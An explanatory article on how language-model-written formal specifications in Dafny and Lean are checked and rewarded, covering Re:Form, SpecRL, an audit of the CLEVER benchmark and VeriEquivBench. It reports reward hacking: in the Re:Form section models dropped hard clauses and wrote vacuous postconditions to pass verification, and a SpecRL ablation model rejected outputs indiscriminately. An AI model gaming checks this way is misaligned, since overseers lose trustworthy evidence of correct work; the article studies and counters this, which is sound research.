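A lemma is a statement for Dafny to prove, and the empty braces mean that Dafny gets no hints. `SamePre` is the lemma that the two preconditions hold for the same inputs. `SamePost` is the lemma that the two postconditions accept the same outputs whenever both preconditions hold. In this example, the program returns the largest element `m` of an array `a`. The original precondition is `a.Length >= 1` and GPT-4's is `a.Length > 0`, and Dafny proves both lemmas by itself. But Dafny can fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent even when they are, as it did with two ways of stating that an element occurs only once in an array.

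Sun and colleagues tried the check on 60 textbook programs. When the descriptions and specifications were correct, GPT-4's first attempt matched the original specification in 51 cases. The check rejected all 60 when they weakened only the original specification. When they weakened the description in the same way too, it rejected only 44, and only 30 if GPT-4 had ten attempts to produce a match. GPT-4 was then working from a description with the same omission as the weakened specification, and the comparison can't expose an error that both specifications share.

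### The three rewards in Re:Form

*Re:Form* (Yan et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) uses a comparison of this kind to train models. The model receives Dafny code without its specification and returns the whole program with a new specification, plus any loop invariants that Dafny needs for the proof. It gets no English description, so it has to work out what the program does from the code.

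Each answer can earn three rewards:

- **Syntax:** the program compiles.
- **Verification:** Dafny proves that the code meets the generated specification.
- **Subset:** Dafny proves that the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference.

Yan and colleagues added the subset reward because their models exploited the verification reward. The models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"`, which every program satisfies.

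The subset test consists of two implications, where GT ("ground truth") is the reference and GEN is the generated specification:

- GT_pre ⇒ GEN_pre
- GT_pre ⇒ (GEN_post ⇒ GT_post)

These are P → P' and P ∧ Q' → Q in a different notation.

The paper's worked example is a loop that subtracts 1 from `k` a total of `n` times:

```dafny
method main(n: int, k: int) returns (k_out: int)
{
  k_out := k;
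  var j: int := 0;
  while (j < n)
  {
    j := j + 1;
    k_out := k_out - 1;
  }
}
```

| | Reference | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `n > 0` and `k > n` | `n >= 0` and `k >= 0` |
| Postcondition | `k_out >= 0` | `k_out == k - n` |

To compare the two, Yan and colleagues write each implication as an assertion, insert both assertions into the code, and run Dafny:

```dafny
assert (n > 0 && k > n) ==> (n >= 0 && k >= 0);
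assert (n > 0 && k > n) ==> (k_out == k - n ==> k_out >= 0);
```

The published version of the first assertion has `>=` instead of `>` in the reference precondition, apparently by mistake. Both assertions are true. If `n` is positive and `k` is larger than `n`, then neither `n` nor `k` is negative. If the output is also equal to `k - n`, then the output is positive and therefore at least 0.

The placement of the assertions matters. If the method still had its generated precondition, Dafny would assume `n >= 0` and `k >= 0`, and the first assertion would hold whatever the reference required. The second assertion has a similar problem in code without loops. After the statement `y := x + 1`, Dafny could prove a reference postcondition about `y` from the code alone, even if the generated postcondition were `true`. Clover's separate lemmas avoid both problems because they contain no code.

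### Why the test runs in one direction

The generated specification for the loop is better than the reference. For `n = 1` and `k = 3`, the code returns 2. The generated postcondition accepts only 2, but the reference accepts every non-negative number. The generated precondition also covers inputs that the reference leaves out, such as `n = 0` and `k = 0`. Either difference would make an equivalence test reject the generated specification. Yan and colleagues wanted models to be able to surpass the references, so they don't test whether the reference is at least as strong as the generated specification.

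Another of their examples shows how easily a supposed improvement can leave a gap. A program searches a square grid for a princess, marked `p`. The reference requires the grid to contain a `p` and the returned position to hold one. A model trained with the subset reward dropped the requirement on the grid and used the position (−1, −1) for a grid without a princess. Its postcondition has two clauses:

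- If both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no `p`.
- If neither coordinate is −1, the position lies inside the grid and holds a `p`.

As printed, this specification is not strictly stronger than the reference, although Yan and colleagues describe it that way. The position (−1, 5) satisfies both clauses because exactly one coordinate is −1, so neither clause's condition applies. This position violates the reference, so P ∧ Q' → Q fails. Applying the second clause whenever at least one coordinate differs from −1 would fix the problem. Dafny could have missed it if the assertions were at a point in the code where more facts about the position were already available to the verifier.

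A one-way test alone would also reward a contradictory postcondition. The verification reward prevents this because the given code has to meet the generated specification, which shows that the specification can be satisfied. Code can't pass by running forever, because by default Dafny also requires a proof that each method terminates.

Yan and colleagues also trained a variant without the verification reward. Its output verified somewhat less often than their main model's but still more often than that of the model before reinforcement learning, so it can't have been writing mainly contradictions. The variant wrote postconditions that they call novel for over 17% of programs, compared with about 8% for the main model. But "novel" means narrower than everything that earlier model wrote in 128 attempts, and a false postcondition could fit that definition.

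### Specifications that restate the code

A postcondition that restates the code can earn the full reward, as long as the code meets the reference. If the code is deterministic, that postcondition is the strongest one the code can meet, so a reward for strength can't penalise it.

Some of the paper's successful examples come close to restating the code. For a method whose only statement is `y := 100 / x`, the trained model wrote the postcondition `y == 100 / x`. The first example of a novel specification is for the method `ApplyFading`, which multiplies each number in a list by either `k` or 4.0. The code contains the expression `if selective then k else 4.0`, and the new postcondition is that each output equals the corresponding input multiplied by the same expression.

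A programmer who calls `ApplyFading` can use this postcondition without reading the method's body, but it doesn't help them check whether 4.0 was the right factor. Since the model works only from the code, its specification can precisely describe a mistake in the code without identifying it as one.

### References written by a language model

A reference from an independent source could expose such a mistake, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet derived the references in *Re:Form* from the same code.

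The dataset contains about 20,000 Dafny functions. Very little Dafny code exists online, and only about 1,200 of the samples that Yan and colleagues collected remained after cleaning. Most of the dataset started as Python. Claude translated each Python program into Dafny without a specification and then wrote specifications for the main function and its helpers. When Dafny reported errors, Claude had up to ten attempts to fix them, and Yan and colleagues discarded programs that still failed. They chose Claude because it converted 55 of 100 trial programs, more than any of the seven other models they tried. People designed the prompts and spot-checked the results but didn't write any specifications.

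A successful Dafny check shows that a reference agrees with the translated code. If the Python program had a bug, or Claude introduced one during translation, the same bug can appear in both the code and the reference.

The paper includes a faulty absolute-value method that returns `x` unchanged. If this method had been in the training data, Dafny would have accepted `y == x` as a reference postcondition, because it correctly describes what the code does. The postcondition `y >= 0`, which the method's name suggests, would fail verification, while `y == x` would earn all three rewards.

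When Yan and colleagues gave this method to their trained model, it wrote `y >= 0`, and Dafny's rejection exposed the bug. The model exposed a similar bug in a method that should return the larger of two numbers. So the model could still infer a method's purpose after training. But when a method's code doesn't match its purpose, the reward favours a specification that matches the code.

Some references are also strange for reasons other than a bug. The reference for one weather-data program requires temperature, humidity and air pressure all to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The model's precondition required humidity and pressure to be at least 0. It fails P → P' because the reference allows a humidity of −5. Yan and colleagues use this case to illustrate weak specifications, although the model's limits make more sense than the reference's.

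### What the subset reward changed

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning first taught each model to imitate 3,000 programs with Claude's specifications, and reinforcement learning then used another 4,500 programs. The table gives results for one attempt at each of 512 held-out programs. The first number in each cell is the percentage of specifications that verified, and the second is the percentage that Dafny proved at least as strong as the reference.

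| Parameters | Fine-tuning only | With syntax and verification rewards | With all three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

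Without the subset reward, the smallest model's output verified almost three times as often as before, but its share of sufficiently strong specifications barely changed. Most of the additional verified outputs therefore had specifications that were too weak, or at least not provably strong enough. Adding the subset reward lowered the verification rate and raised the share of sufficiently strong specifications at every model size. GPT-4o, without special training for the task, had a verification rate of 12.1% and produced sufficiently strong specifications 7.0% of the time.

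The held-out programs came from the same pipeline as the training programs, so the fine-tuned models had already been trained to write specifications in Claude's style. This gave them an advantage over GPT-4o, but it can't explain the differences between the reward schemes, because they all started from the same fine-tuned models.

Trivial specifications became rare with the subset reward. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a trained 3-billion-parameter model and found only 4 trivial specifications, such as `ensures true`. They classed 60 of the failures as weak and 51 as impossible to verify. The "weak" group includes cases where the comparison itself failed to parse, so the model may not have been at fault in all 60.

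For a harder test, they built DafnyComp, a benchmark of programs that each combine several functions. They took Python solutions to LeetCode problems, keeping functions with one input, one output and fairly complex control flow. Claude designed patterns of calls between functions, and the pipeline combined the functions to follow these patterns and translated the results into Dafny. Language models again wrote the reference specifications, and the benchmark includes only programs that Dafny could verify.

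Specifications matter more in longer chains of functions, because when one function calls another, Dafny relies on the called function's specification and ignores its body. Suppose one function divides by the result of another. If the called function's postcondition doesn't exclude 0, Dafny can't prove that the division is safe, even if the code never returns 0.

On 300 DafnyComp programs, reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's verification rate from 8.3% to 14.0%. The share of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%, an increase of 9 programs, which Yan and colleagues report as a relative gain of 63.8%. The Claude model that had generated their training data had a verification rate of only 2.7% in one attempt. Both models thus failed on most of the programs, even though each program had at least one specification that Dafny could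 verify.

### Counting rejected outputs

The subset reward has only two values, so a specification that almost implies the reference earns no more than a trivial one, and a specification that already passes earns nothing more for being improved. In the loop example, the generated precondition `k >= 0` is unnecessary, because the code returns `k - n` for every `k` as long as `n` isn't negative. Removing it would not increase the model's reward, since the specification already passes.

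In SpecRL, Huang and colleagues replace the reference in the reward with a set of wrong outputs. They construct the set once for each program, before training:

1. A language model proposes inputs, usually five.
2. The program runs on each input to produce the actual output.
3. A language model proposes about three wrong outputs for each input, chosen to slip past a weak specification.
4. For a program whose specification already rejects many of them, a language model looks for gaps and may request harder cases.

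During training, a generated specification earns 0.05 if the answer contains usable Dafny code, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. It earns up to 0.50 more in proportion to the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Each stage counts only if the previous ones succeeded. An answer scores 0 if it changes the code, contains an `assume` statement, or uses an obviously empty condition such as `ensures true` or `requires false`.

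A method called `findItem` illustrates the difference. It searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`, which is true or false. Huang and colleagues compare the reference with two specifications from trained models, using eight wrong outputs:

| Source | Postcondition | Wrong outputs rejected | SpecRL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | If `found` is true, some item matches | 2 of 8 | 0.625 |
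| Subset-style reward | The same, and if the first item matches, `found` is true | 5 of 8 | 0.8125 |
| SpecRL | `found` is true exactly when some item matches | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The reference allows a program that always returns false. Adding the clause about the first item makes the specification stronger than the reference, so it earns the full subset reward, even though it still allows a program that ignores every later item. Only the graded reward is higher for a specification that covers the whole list.

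The training algorithm makes this difference important. Both projects use GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If eight specifications all verify but none implies the reference, a two-valued reward gives them the same score and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The same happens if all eight imply the reference. A graded reward can still favour those that reject more wrong outputs.

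### Graded against two-valued rewards

Huang and colleagues compared SpecRL with their own version of *Re:Form*'s training. Both started from the same fine-tuned models and used the same programs and settings, but one had a two-valued reward for implying the reference and the other a graded reward for rejecting wrong outputs. Neither trained on DafnyComp, of which 232 programs were suitable for the test. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per program:

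| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.21% | 21.35% | 6.47% |
| Two-valued reward | 14.22% | 19.98% | 7.76% |
| Graded reward | 16.81% | 27.00% | 9.05% |

SpecRL's advantage on rejected outputs is unsurprising, since that is what its reward measured. The figures in this column are higher than the verification rates, so they must include specifications that didn't verify. A false specification can reject wrong outputs by rejecting nearly everything, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean the specifications are good.

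The last column is better evidence, because SpecRL's reward never used the references. The SpecRL model was trained on wrong outputs, but it still did better on this measure than the model trained directly on it. With eight attempts, the difference is 21 programs against 18, which is too small to conclude much from. The gap is clearer for single attempts, at 5.87% against 3.02%, and SpecRL was also ahead at the three smaller model sizes.

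SpecRL also verified more programs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more precise specifications, since Dafny uses a function's specification when verifying the functions that call it. On 107 programs from DafnyBench, an older collection of mostly shorter programs, SpecRL's lead in single attempts was smaller, at 26.40% verified against 24.77%.

These results favour the graded reward, but they don't isolate the effect of grading, because SpecRL also changes what the reward measures. The subset reward depends on a reference that may be weak, while SpecRL's reward depends on the program's actual outputs. A two-valued reward for rejecting every wrong output, or a graded one for the share of reference clauses that a specification implies, would help separate the two effects. The findItem case suggests that weak references are part of the explanation, since the reference there was so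 weak that the subset reward soon offered nothing more for a stronger specification.

An experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model confirms that verification is still necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed verification from the reward, the share of wrong outputs rejected in single attempts rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but the verification rate fell below its level before reinforcement learning, 1.72%. The model had learned to reject outputs whether or not the code could produce them, which exploits the same weakness that lets a contradictory postcondition pass a one-way comparison.

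With the verification stage in place, a model can't raise its score by rejecting too much, because Dafny has to prove that the code's real outputs are acceptable. The tests can still miss a weakness, because they use about 12 wrong outputs per program, and a specification may reject all of them but accept others. The method also needs postconditions that a computer can evaluate, so Huang and colleagues had to drop 17.0% of the otherwise suitable programs in their main training source.

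SpecRL also doesn't solve the problem of faulty code. The faulty absolute-value method returns −3 for the input −3, so SpecRL would record −3 as the actual output and could include 3 among the wrong outputs. A model would then earn a higher reward for a specification that rejects the correct answer.

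## Errors and ambiguity in the reference

A comparison with a reference specification is only as reliable as the reference. Ye and colleagues noted in 2025 that CLEVER's equivalence check assumes the reference is sound and complete. Thakur and colleagues wrote CLEVER's references by hand, had a second person review each one, and presented them as complete. In 2026, Sosso and colleagues audited all 161 CLEVER entries and judged 80 of the references faulty.

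### How the audit worked

The audit used three agents, meaning language models that use tools over many steps: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. All three could search Lean's mathematical library and received Lean's feedback as they worked. In each run, an agent had one attempt per entry. An attempt could take up to an hour for Claude and GPT-5.4, and up to four hours for Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster.

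For each entry, the agent first wrote a specification from the description. A fresh copy of the agent then received this specification and the reference, tried to prove them equivalent, and reported one of four flags:

- OK: the proof is complete and compiles.
- FAIL: the agent didn't manage to finish a proof.
- ISSUE: no proof is possible, because at least one of the specifications contradicts the description or the test cases.
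- MISMATCH: no proof is possible, because the specifications follow two different but defensible readings of the description.

An agent that reported ISSUE or MISMATCH had to support the report with an argument or a counterexample. Claude later sorted these reports by which specification was at fault or, for mismatches, which was stronger.

Sosso and colleagues then score each generated specification in two ways. Under CLEVER's rule, it is *accepted* if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference. It is *valid* if the agent judged it a defensible reading of the description, even if it differs from the reference.

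Claude went through the benchmark three times. The first prompt contained little more than the task. The second added example inputs and outputs, and guidelines Claude had derived from its first run. The third asked for up to four readings of each of the 105 entries that the second run had left without a proof. Sosso and colleagues combined the three runs into one verdict per entry. If any run found a fault in the reference, that outweighed a successful proof in another run.

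| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| Faulty reference | 80 |
| Faulty helper function that the reference relies on | 1 |
| Equivalence proved and no fault found | 65 |
| Sound reference, but every valid specification read the task differently | 13 |
| No valid specification | 2 |

Since these verdicts come from Claude alone, we checked them against the other two systems. Of the 81 entries Claude judged faulty, GPT-5.4 found a fault in 76 and Kimi in 62, and at least one of them found a fault in 77. Among the other 80 entries, GPT-5.4 reported eight faulty references, and Kimi agreed on one. Claude had classed five of these eight as mismatches, so the systems disagree mainly about whether a reference is a defensible reading or an error. All three systems flagged only 8 of the 13 mismatch entries as MISMATCH.

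The models may have seen CLEVER's references in training. But a model that had memorized a reference would tend to reproduce it, errors included, and these models rejected half of the references. Sosso and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, whose training data predates the benchmark, on 16 random entries. It reported 7 of the 9 faulty references and none of the other 7.

The strongest support for the audit is that the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding (80 faulty references, 13 mismatches, and 4 entries that are infeasible for other reasons). The team is now correcting the benchmark. However, it reviewed findings that came with an argument, so its agreement provides little evidence about faults that the audit missed. Its agreement also doesn't cover the claim that a particular model's specification was valid. The agents made that judgement, although the auditors inspected Claude's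 output.

### How references go wrong

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain a mistake in the translation into Lean and 34 misstate the task, including two that do both. The full breakdown adds up to 85 because five references have two kinds of fault.

| Fault | References |
|---|---|
| Misreading of the task | 21 |
| "And" in place of "implies", or the reverse | 15 |
| Operator precedence | 12 |
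| Missing constraint | 8 |
| A requirement that covers inputs where nothing can satisfy it | 7 |
| Arithmetic on natural numbers | 4 |
| Lookup at a position that doesn't exist | 4 |
| Missing edge case | 4 |
| Mismatched number types | 3 |
| An "or" that is trivially true | 3 |
| A "there is" that is trivially true | 2 |
| Extra constraint | 2 |

Entry 152 shows the confusion between "and" and "implies". It supplies two lists of equal length, match scores and somebody's guesses, and asks how far off each guess was. Here is a simplified version of the mistake:

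```lean
def differences_spec (f : List Int → List Int → List Nat)
    (scores guesses : List Int) : Prop :=
  scores.length = guesses.length ∧
  f scores guesses =
    List.zipWith (fun s g => (s - g).natAbs) scores guesses

theorem no_program_meets_it (f : List Int → List Int → List Nat) :
    ¬ ∀ scores guesses, differences_spec f scores guesses := by
  intro h
  have h1 := (h [0] []).1
  simp at h1
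```

The condition that the two lists have equal length should only limit which inputs the specification covers. The ∧ instead requires every pair of lists to have equal length. No program can satisfy this, because `[0]` and `[]` have different lengths. Replacing the ∧ with → fixes the problem.

CLEVER's format makes this mistake easy because it has no separate precondition, so authors have to attach every input condition with the right connective. VERINA's separate preconditions make the mistake less likely.

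The same confusion can also make a reference too weak. In entry 84, the output should be a string of binary digits, but the reference makes this check the premise of an implication, so a program that returns anything else doesn't have to meet the other requirements. Judging by the audit's one-line summaries, about ten of the 15 references with this fault are too strong and about five are too weak.

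Precedence errors come from missing brackets. Lean groups → more tightly than ↔, and ∧ more tightly than either. Entry 75 asks whether a number below 100 is the product of three primes. In simplified form:

```lean
-- As written
a < 100 → result = true ↔ ProductOfThreePrimes a

-- As Lean groups it
(a < 100 → result = true) ↔ ProductOfThreePrimes a

-- As intended
a < 100 → (result = true ↔ ProductOfThreePrimes a)
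```

For `a = 101`, the bracketed implication in Lean's version is true whatever the program returns, because 101 isn't below 100. But the right side is false, because 101 is prime and so isn't a product of three primes. So no result can satisfy the specification for this input. In entry 51, which asks for a text without its vowels, a similar mistake makes the specification too weak, and a program that always returns the empty text passes.

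Arithmetic can go wrong because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero:

```lean
#guard (1 - 3 : Nat) = 0
#guard (1 - 3 : Int) = -2
```

Entry 153 ranks names by the number of uppercase letters minus the number of lowercase letters. "aBcd" scores −2, so it ranks above "abc", which scores −3. The reference does the subtraction in natural numbers, which can't be negative, so both names score 0.

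Looking up a position outside a list or string causes similar problems, because Lean then returns a default value, which for characters is the letter A. The task in entry 64 is to count the vowels in a word. When the word is empty, the reference looks up its first character, gets an A, and treats it as a vowel, so no count satisfies the reference.

Many of the plain misreadings are just as small. Entry 94 concerns the largest prime in a list, but the reference picks out the smallest. If `p` is the chosen prime, the whole difference lies in one inequality:

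```lean
-- Largest
∀ q ∈ lst, Nat.Prime q → q ≤ p

-- Smallest
∀ q ∈ lst, Nat.Prime q → p ≤ q
```

Other references specify decrypting a message instead of encrypting it, or adding up the elements at odd positions instead of even ones. All of these compile, and a reviewer who expects the right condition can easily miss the error.

### What faulty references do to a score

The effect of a fault depends on which programs the reference still admits. In the table, a specification "with the same fault" is one that admits the same programs as the reference.

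| Reference | Correct specification | Specification with the same fault | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Fails equivalence, passes the one-way rule | Passes | Passes | Passes if it exploits the gap |
| Unsatisfiable | Fails both | Passes vacuously | Fails | Fails |
| Satisfiable, but describes another task | Fails both | Passes | Fails | Passes if it solves that other task |

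Weak references are the most dangerous in training because they accept wrong programs. Unsatisfiable references mostly waste effort, since no program can pass. A reference that describes another task, like the one that picks the smallest prime, rewards solutions to the wrong task.

Agents can write programs that satisfy many of the 81 faulty references. Claude proved a program correct against 34 of them, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. In these runs the agents wrote their programs from the reference, so they could satisfy it even where it misstated the task. Sosso and colleagues looked separately at 17 entries whose type of fault usually weakens a specification. Claude proved a program correct for 13 of these, but for only 21 of the other 64 faulty entries.

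A proof of equivalence doesn't guarantee that a reference is correct, either. The task in entry 95 is to check whether the keys of a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case. Changing the case of a digit has no effect, so the reference treats a key like "1" as both. GPT-5.4's first specification had the same flaw, and Lean accepted the proof that the two were equivalent. The flaw became apparent only in the second run, when the agent had test cases.

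Faulty references also explain most of the gap between Claude's two scores. Over its three runs, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 entries but an accepted one for only 67. Of the 92 entries with a valid specification but no accepted one, 79 have a faulty reference or helper, and the other 13 are the mismatches. Proof ability hardly mattered, since Claude ran out of time on only 4 entries in the first run.

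The end-to-end results need the same adjustment. Claude's best total under CLEVER's rules is 59 of 161 entries, or 37%. But only 78 entries have both a sound reference and a feasible task, and Claude solved 76% of those.

### Descriptions with two defensible readings

Correcting all 80 references would still leave the 13 mismatches, because a reference records only one reading of its description. Entry 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list and doesn't mention their order:

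```lean
def positives_in_order (f : List Int → List Int)
    (l : List Int) : Prop :=
  f l = l.filter (fun x => decide (0 < x))

def positives_any_order (f : List Int → List Int)
    (l : List Int) : Prop :=
  (f l).Perm (l.filter (fun x => decide (0 < x)))
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. For the input [5, −1, 2], the first specification accepts only [5, 2], while the second also accepts [2, 5]. The reference allows any order, but the models' specifications require the original order. A programmer could defend either choice, but the two specifications aren't equivalent.

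Other mismatches involve unusual inputs. The task in entry 0 is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. If the list has fewer than two numbers, the reference accepts any answer, but the generated specifications require "false". Entry 21 rescales a list so that its smallest number becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, and the description doesn't define the result when all the numbers are equal. Entry 57 checks whether a list is monotonic, and the readings contradict each other on lists with repeated neighbours, such as [1, 2, 2, 3].

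Entry 32, the oddest case, requires a program to find a rational root of a polynomial. The reference accepts an approximate root, within a tolerance that is not in the description, while every generated specification required an exact root. The generated specifications follow the description literally, but no program can satisfy them, because some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have a real root but no rational one.

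Sosso and colleagues had Claude classify the causes of its mismatches across all three runs. Of 142 causes, 73 concerned the limits of the valid input, 37 concerned conditions on the output such as its order, 22 were structural choices such as how to split a text, and 10 were differences in meaning.

More guidance didn't bring the specifications closer to the references. With the second prompt, Claude's valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but accepted ones fell from 59 to 56 and mismatches rose from 22 to 31. The examples and guidelines helped Claude write better specifications but didn't show which reading the reference was based on.

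Asking for several readings helped only a little. Claude wrote 290 candidates for the 105 remaining entries, and 15 of them, covering 11 entries, were equivalent to the reference. This low count is not strong evidence that models can't guess the intended reading, because 81 of the 105 entries were faulty, and a faithful reading can't match a faulty reference. Among the 24 sound entries, all of which Claude had missed in the second run, 9 had a match, although 5 of those had already succeeded in the first run. Claude failed to match the other 15, even with up to four guesses for each.

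The line between a fault and an ambiguity can also be unclear. Entry 27 asks for a text with upper and lower case swapped. Its reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case of the input letter, so "Hello" could become "xYYYY". The audit lists this as a fault, but the same paper elsewhere calls it an uncommon yet defensible reading. Few users would want "xYYYY", so "fault" seems the better label, but the figures of 80 and 13 still depend on judgement in borderline cases.

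### How far a one-way rule would help

If a benchmark required only that the generated specification imply the reference, some mismatches would pass. For example, a generated specification that keeps the positive numbers in order would pass against a reference that allows any order, because the first implies the second.

This would solve much of the problem for Claude. In its first run, 15 of the 22 mismatched specifications were stronger than the reference, 1 was weaker and 6 were neither. Claude often specified behaviour that the references left open. Kimi's mismatched specifications were also more often stronger (22) than weaker (7), while GPT-5.4's were more often weaker (12) than stronger (4).

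If every specification judged stronger could also be proved stronger, adding these to the ones accepted in the first run would raise Claude's total from 59 to 74, Kimi's from 34 to 56, and GPT-5.4's only from 49 to 53. Kimi would overtake GPT-5.4 despite having fewer valid specifications in that run (121 against 136). A one-way rule therefore favors models that tend to add requirements, which has little to do with understanding the task. The rule would also accept correct specifications where the reference is too weak, which would change the totals again, but the audit doesn't report how many entries that would affect.

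The rule makes more sense in training, where the extra requirements do little harm if the model must also supply a program that meets them. If the rule were used to measure understanding, it would count GPT-5.4's looser readings as errors even when the description allows them.

### Cheaper ways to find faults

Comparing each reference with a model's specification found the most faults, but it is slow. Claude's proof attempts in the audit cost $2.26 each on average, so one pass over CLEVER would cost roughly $400. Other methods need less computation or reuse work that evaluators already do.

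*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses property-based testing. For each stored test case, the tool checks that the input satisfies the precondition and that the expected output satisfies the postcondition. It then looks for a different output that the postcondition also accepts. Some candidates are random, and others slightly alter the expected output, for example by flipping a Boolean or removing a list element. Without using a language model, the tool flagged 18 CLEVER entries within a day on a laptop, 16 of them for postconditions that were too weak.

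The stored tests flagged 18 references, including 14 of the 80 that the audit found faulty, so they missed the other 66. One likely reason is that the tests mostly contain ordinary inputs, while many of the faults appear only for an empty text, a zero or lists of different lengths.

The tests can also flag a reference that is merely permissive, because they assume that each input has one right output. They flagged entries 29 and 30, whose references allow any order. The CLEVER team acknowledged both as issues when Feng and colleagues reported them, but also accepted the audit's verdict that both are defensible readings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence on mismatches than on clear errors like the one about the smallest prime.

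*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to prove programs correct. Before the model searches for a proof, a tool tests the theorem on random inputs. These tests found counterexamples for 10 entries in CLEVER, 23 in VERINA and 14 in ALGOVERI. A counterexample shows that the program and the specification disagree, but either could be wrong. The method also misses references whose only fault is that they are too weak.

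Full proof attempts have the same limitation. When the audit's agents tried to prove programs correct against the references, they reported faults in about half of the 81 faulty entries (44, 41 and 39).

| Check on CLEVER | Entries flagged | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the reference on outputs (Feng and colleagues) | 18 | Faults on unusual inputs |
| Testing a program against the reference (Li and colleagues) | 10 | References that are too weak |
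| Trying to prove a program correct (Sosso and colleagues) | 39 to 44 | References that a program can satisfy |
| Comparing with a model's specification (Sosso and colleagues) | 80, plus one helper | Faults that both specifications share |

VERINA seems more reliable. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues had several provers work on its existing programs and specifications and found 6 errors: 2 in the logic of a specification, 2 missing preconditions and 2 faulty programs. The experiment only involved proving programs correct, so it could easily have missed weak references.

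In a more comparable check, Feng and colleagues generated specifications for 188 of VERINA's 189 tasks, tried to prove them equivalent to the references, and inspected the remaining cases by hand. They found 150 equivalent pairs, 16 faulty references and 3 errors in their own specifications. The other 19 pairs differed in less serious ways: slightly different preconditions, ambiguous descriptions, or tie-breaking rules that the task didn't require. VERINA has since addressed 15 of the 16 faults.

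VERINA's fault rate of 8.5% is far below CLEVER's 50%. Differences in the two studies' models and methods are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more plausible explanation is that VERINA ran every reference on right and wrong outputs before publication and kept preconditions separate. CLEVER also rewrote conditions so that models couldn't copy them, which made its references harder to write. In VERINA, harmless differences already outnumber faulty references, which suggests that ambiguity will become the main problem as benchmarks contain fewer faults.

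### Better references and clearer descriptions

Most of CLEVER's faults were preventable. The 48 translation slips follow a few patterns, and Sosso and colleagues recommend checking for these while writing a benchmark, using property-based tests and an agent that reviews each reference. Testing outputs and testing programs catch different faults, so it makes sense to do both. Authors could also add the empty list, zero, negative numbers and malformed text to their test inputs, since many references failed on these. An independently generated specification is useful even before the benchmark is used to score models, because the author can look for faults where a proof of equivalence fails.

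A reference can pass every test and still record only one of two good readings of the description. Authors can remove the ambiguity by adding details to the description, such as "keep the original order" or "return false for lists with fewer than two numbers". Sosso and colleagues suggest having a language model list the possible readings and revising the description until only one remains. But a fully detailed description does some of the work of the model being tested. It still tests whether the model can translate a request into logic, but not how the model handles the vague requests that people actually make.

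Another option is to accept a match with any of several references. This works when a description has two or three readings, but each independent choice multiplies the number of readings. If a description leaves open the order of the output, the treatment of duplicates and the result for an empty list, with two options each, it has eight readings. Authors would also have to write and check each extra reference.

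A pair of references could cover many readings. The author would write the loosest and the strictest acceptable specifications, and a model's specification would pass if it was at least as strong as the loose one and no stronger than the strict one. For entry 30, the pair would be the any-order and in-order versions above. The strict specification would also exclude contradictory ones, as long as some program meets it. But this approach fails when the readings contradict each other, as they do for monotonic lists. A program that satisfied both readings would have to answer both "true" and "false" for [1, 2, 2, 3], so no program could meet a strict specification that covers both.

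### Doing without a reference

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference specifications. For each of its 2,389 algorithmic problems, a model has to write a Dafny program and a specification that are equivalent to each other. To establish equivalence, Dafny has to prove that the program meets the specification, which is ordinary verification, and that the specification allows no output except the program's.

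The paper illustrates the second direction with a method `Max` for the larger of two numbers, whose only postcondition is that the result is at least `a`:

```dafny
method OnlyOneOutput(a: int, b: int)
{
  var allowed: int := *;
  assume allowed >= a;
  var actual := Max(a, b);
  assert allowed == actual;
}
```

The first line of the body gives `allowed` an arbitrary value, and the second restricts it to values that satisfy the postcondition. The assertion then requires this value to equal the method's result. With `a = 1` and `b = 2`, the value 7 satisfies the postcondition, but `Max` should return 2, so the assertion fails and the weak specification gets no credit.

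This check doesn't require an expert to write a reference specification, so it scales to thousands of problems. But it requires every specification to determine a single output, so one that correctly allows several outputs will fail. To pass, the model has to specify whichever output its program happens to produce.

The check also doesn't involve the user's request, so `dropLast` would pass as an answer to the `removeElement` task if its specification described it exactly. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a language model translates the specification back into English so the user can confirm that it matches what they wanted. The user can also notice ambiguities at this step, for example by objecting to "in any order". In their experiments, however, Claude 4 took the user's place, so the final judgment came from a language model and was not formally proved.

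The results show why the second step matters. On 300 newly created problems, GPT-5 produced equivalent programs and specifications most often, at a rate of 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Zeng and colleagues found that these solutions often simplified the task and did not do what the user had asked. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best performer on an older, easier benchmark, solved none of the new problems once the specification also had to match the request.

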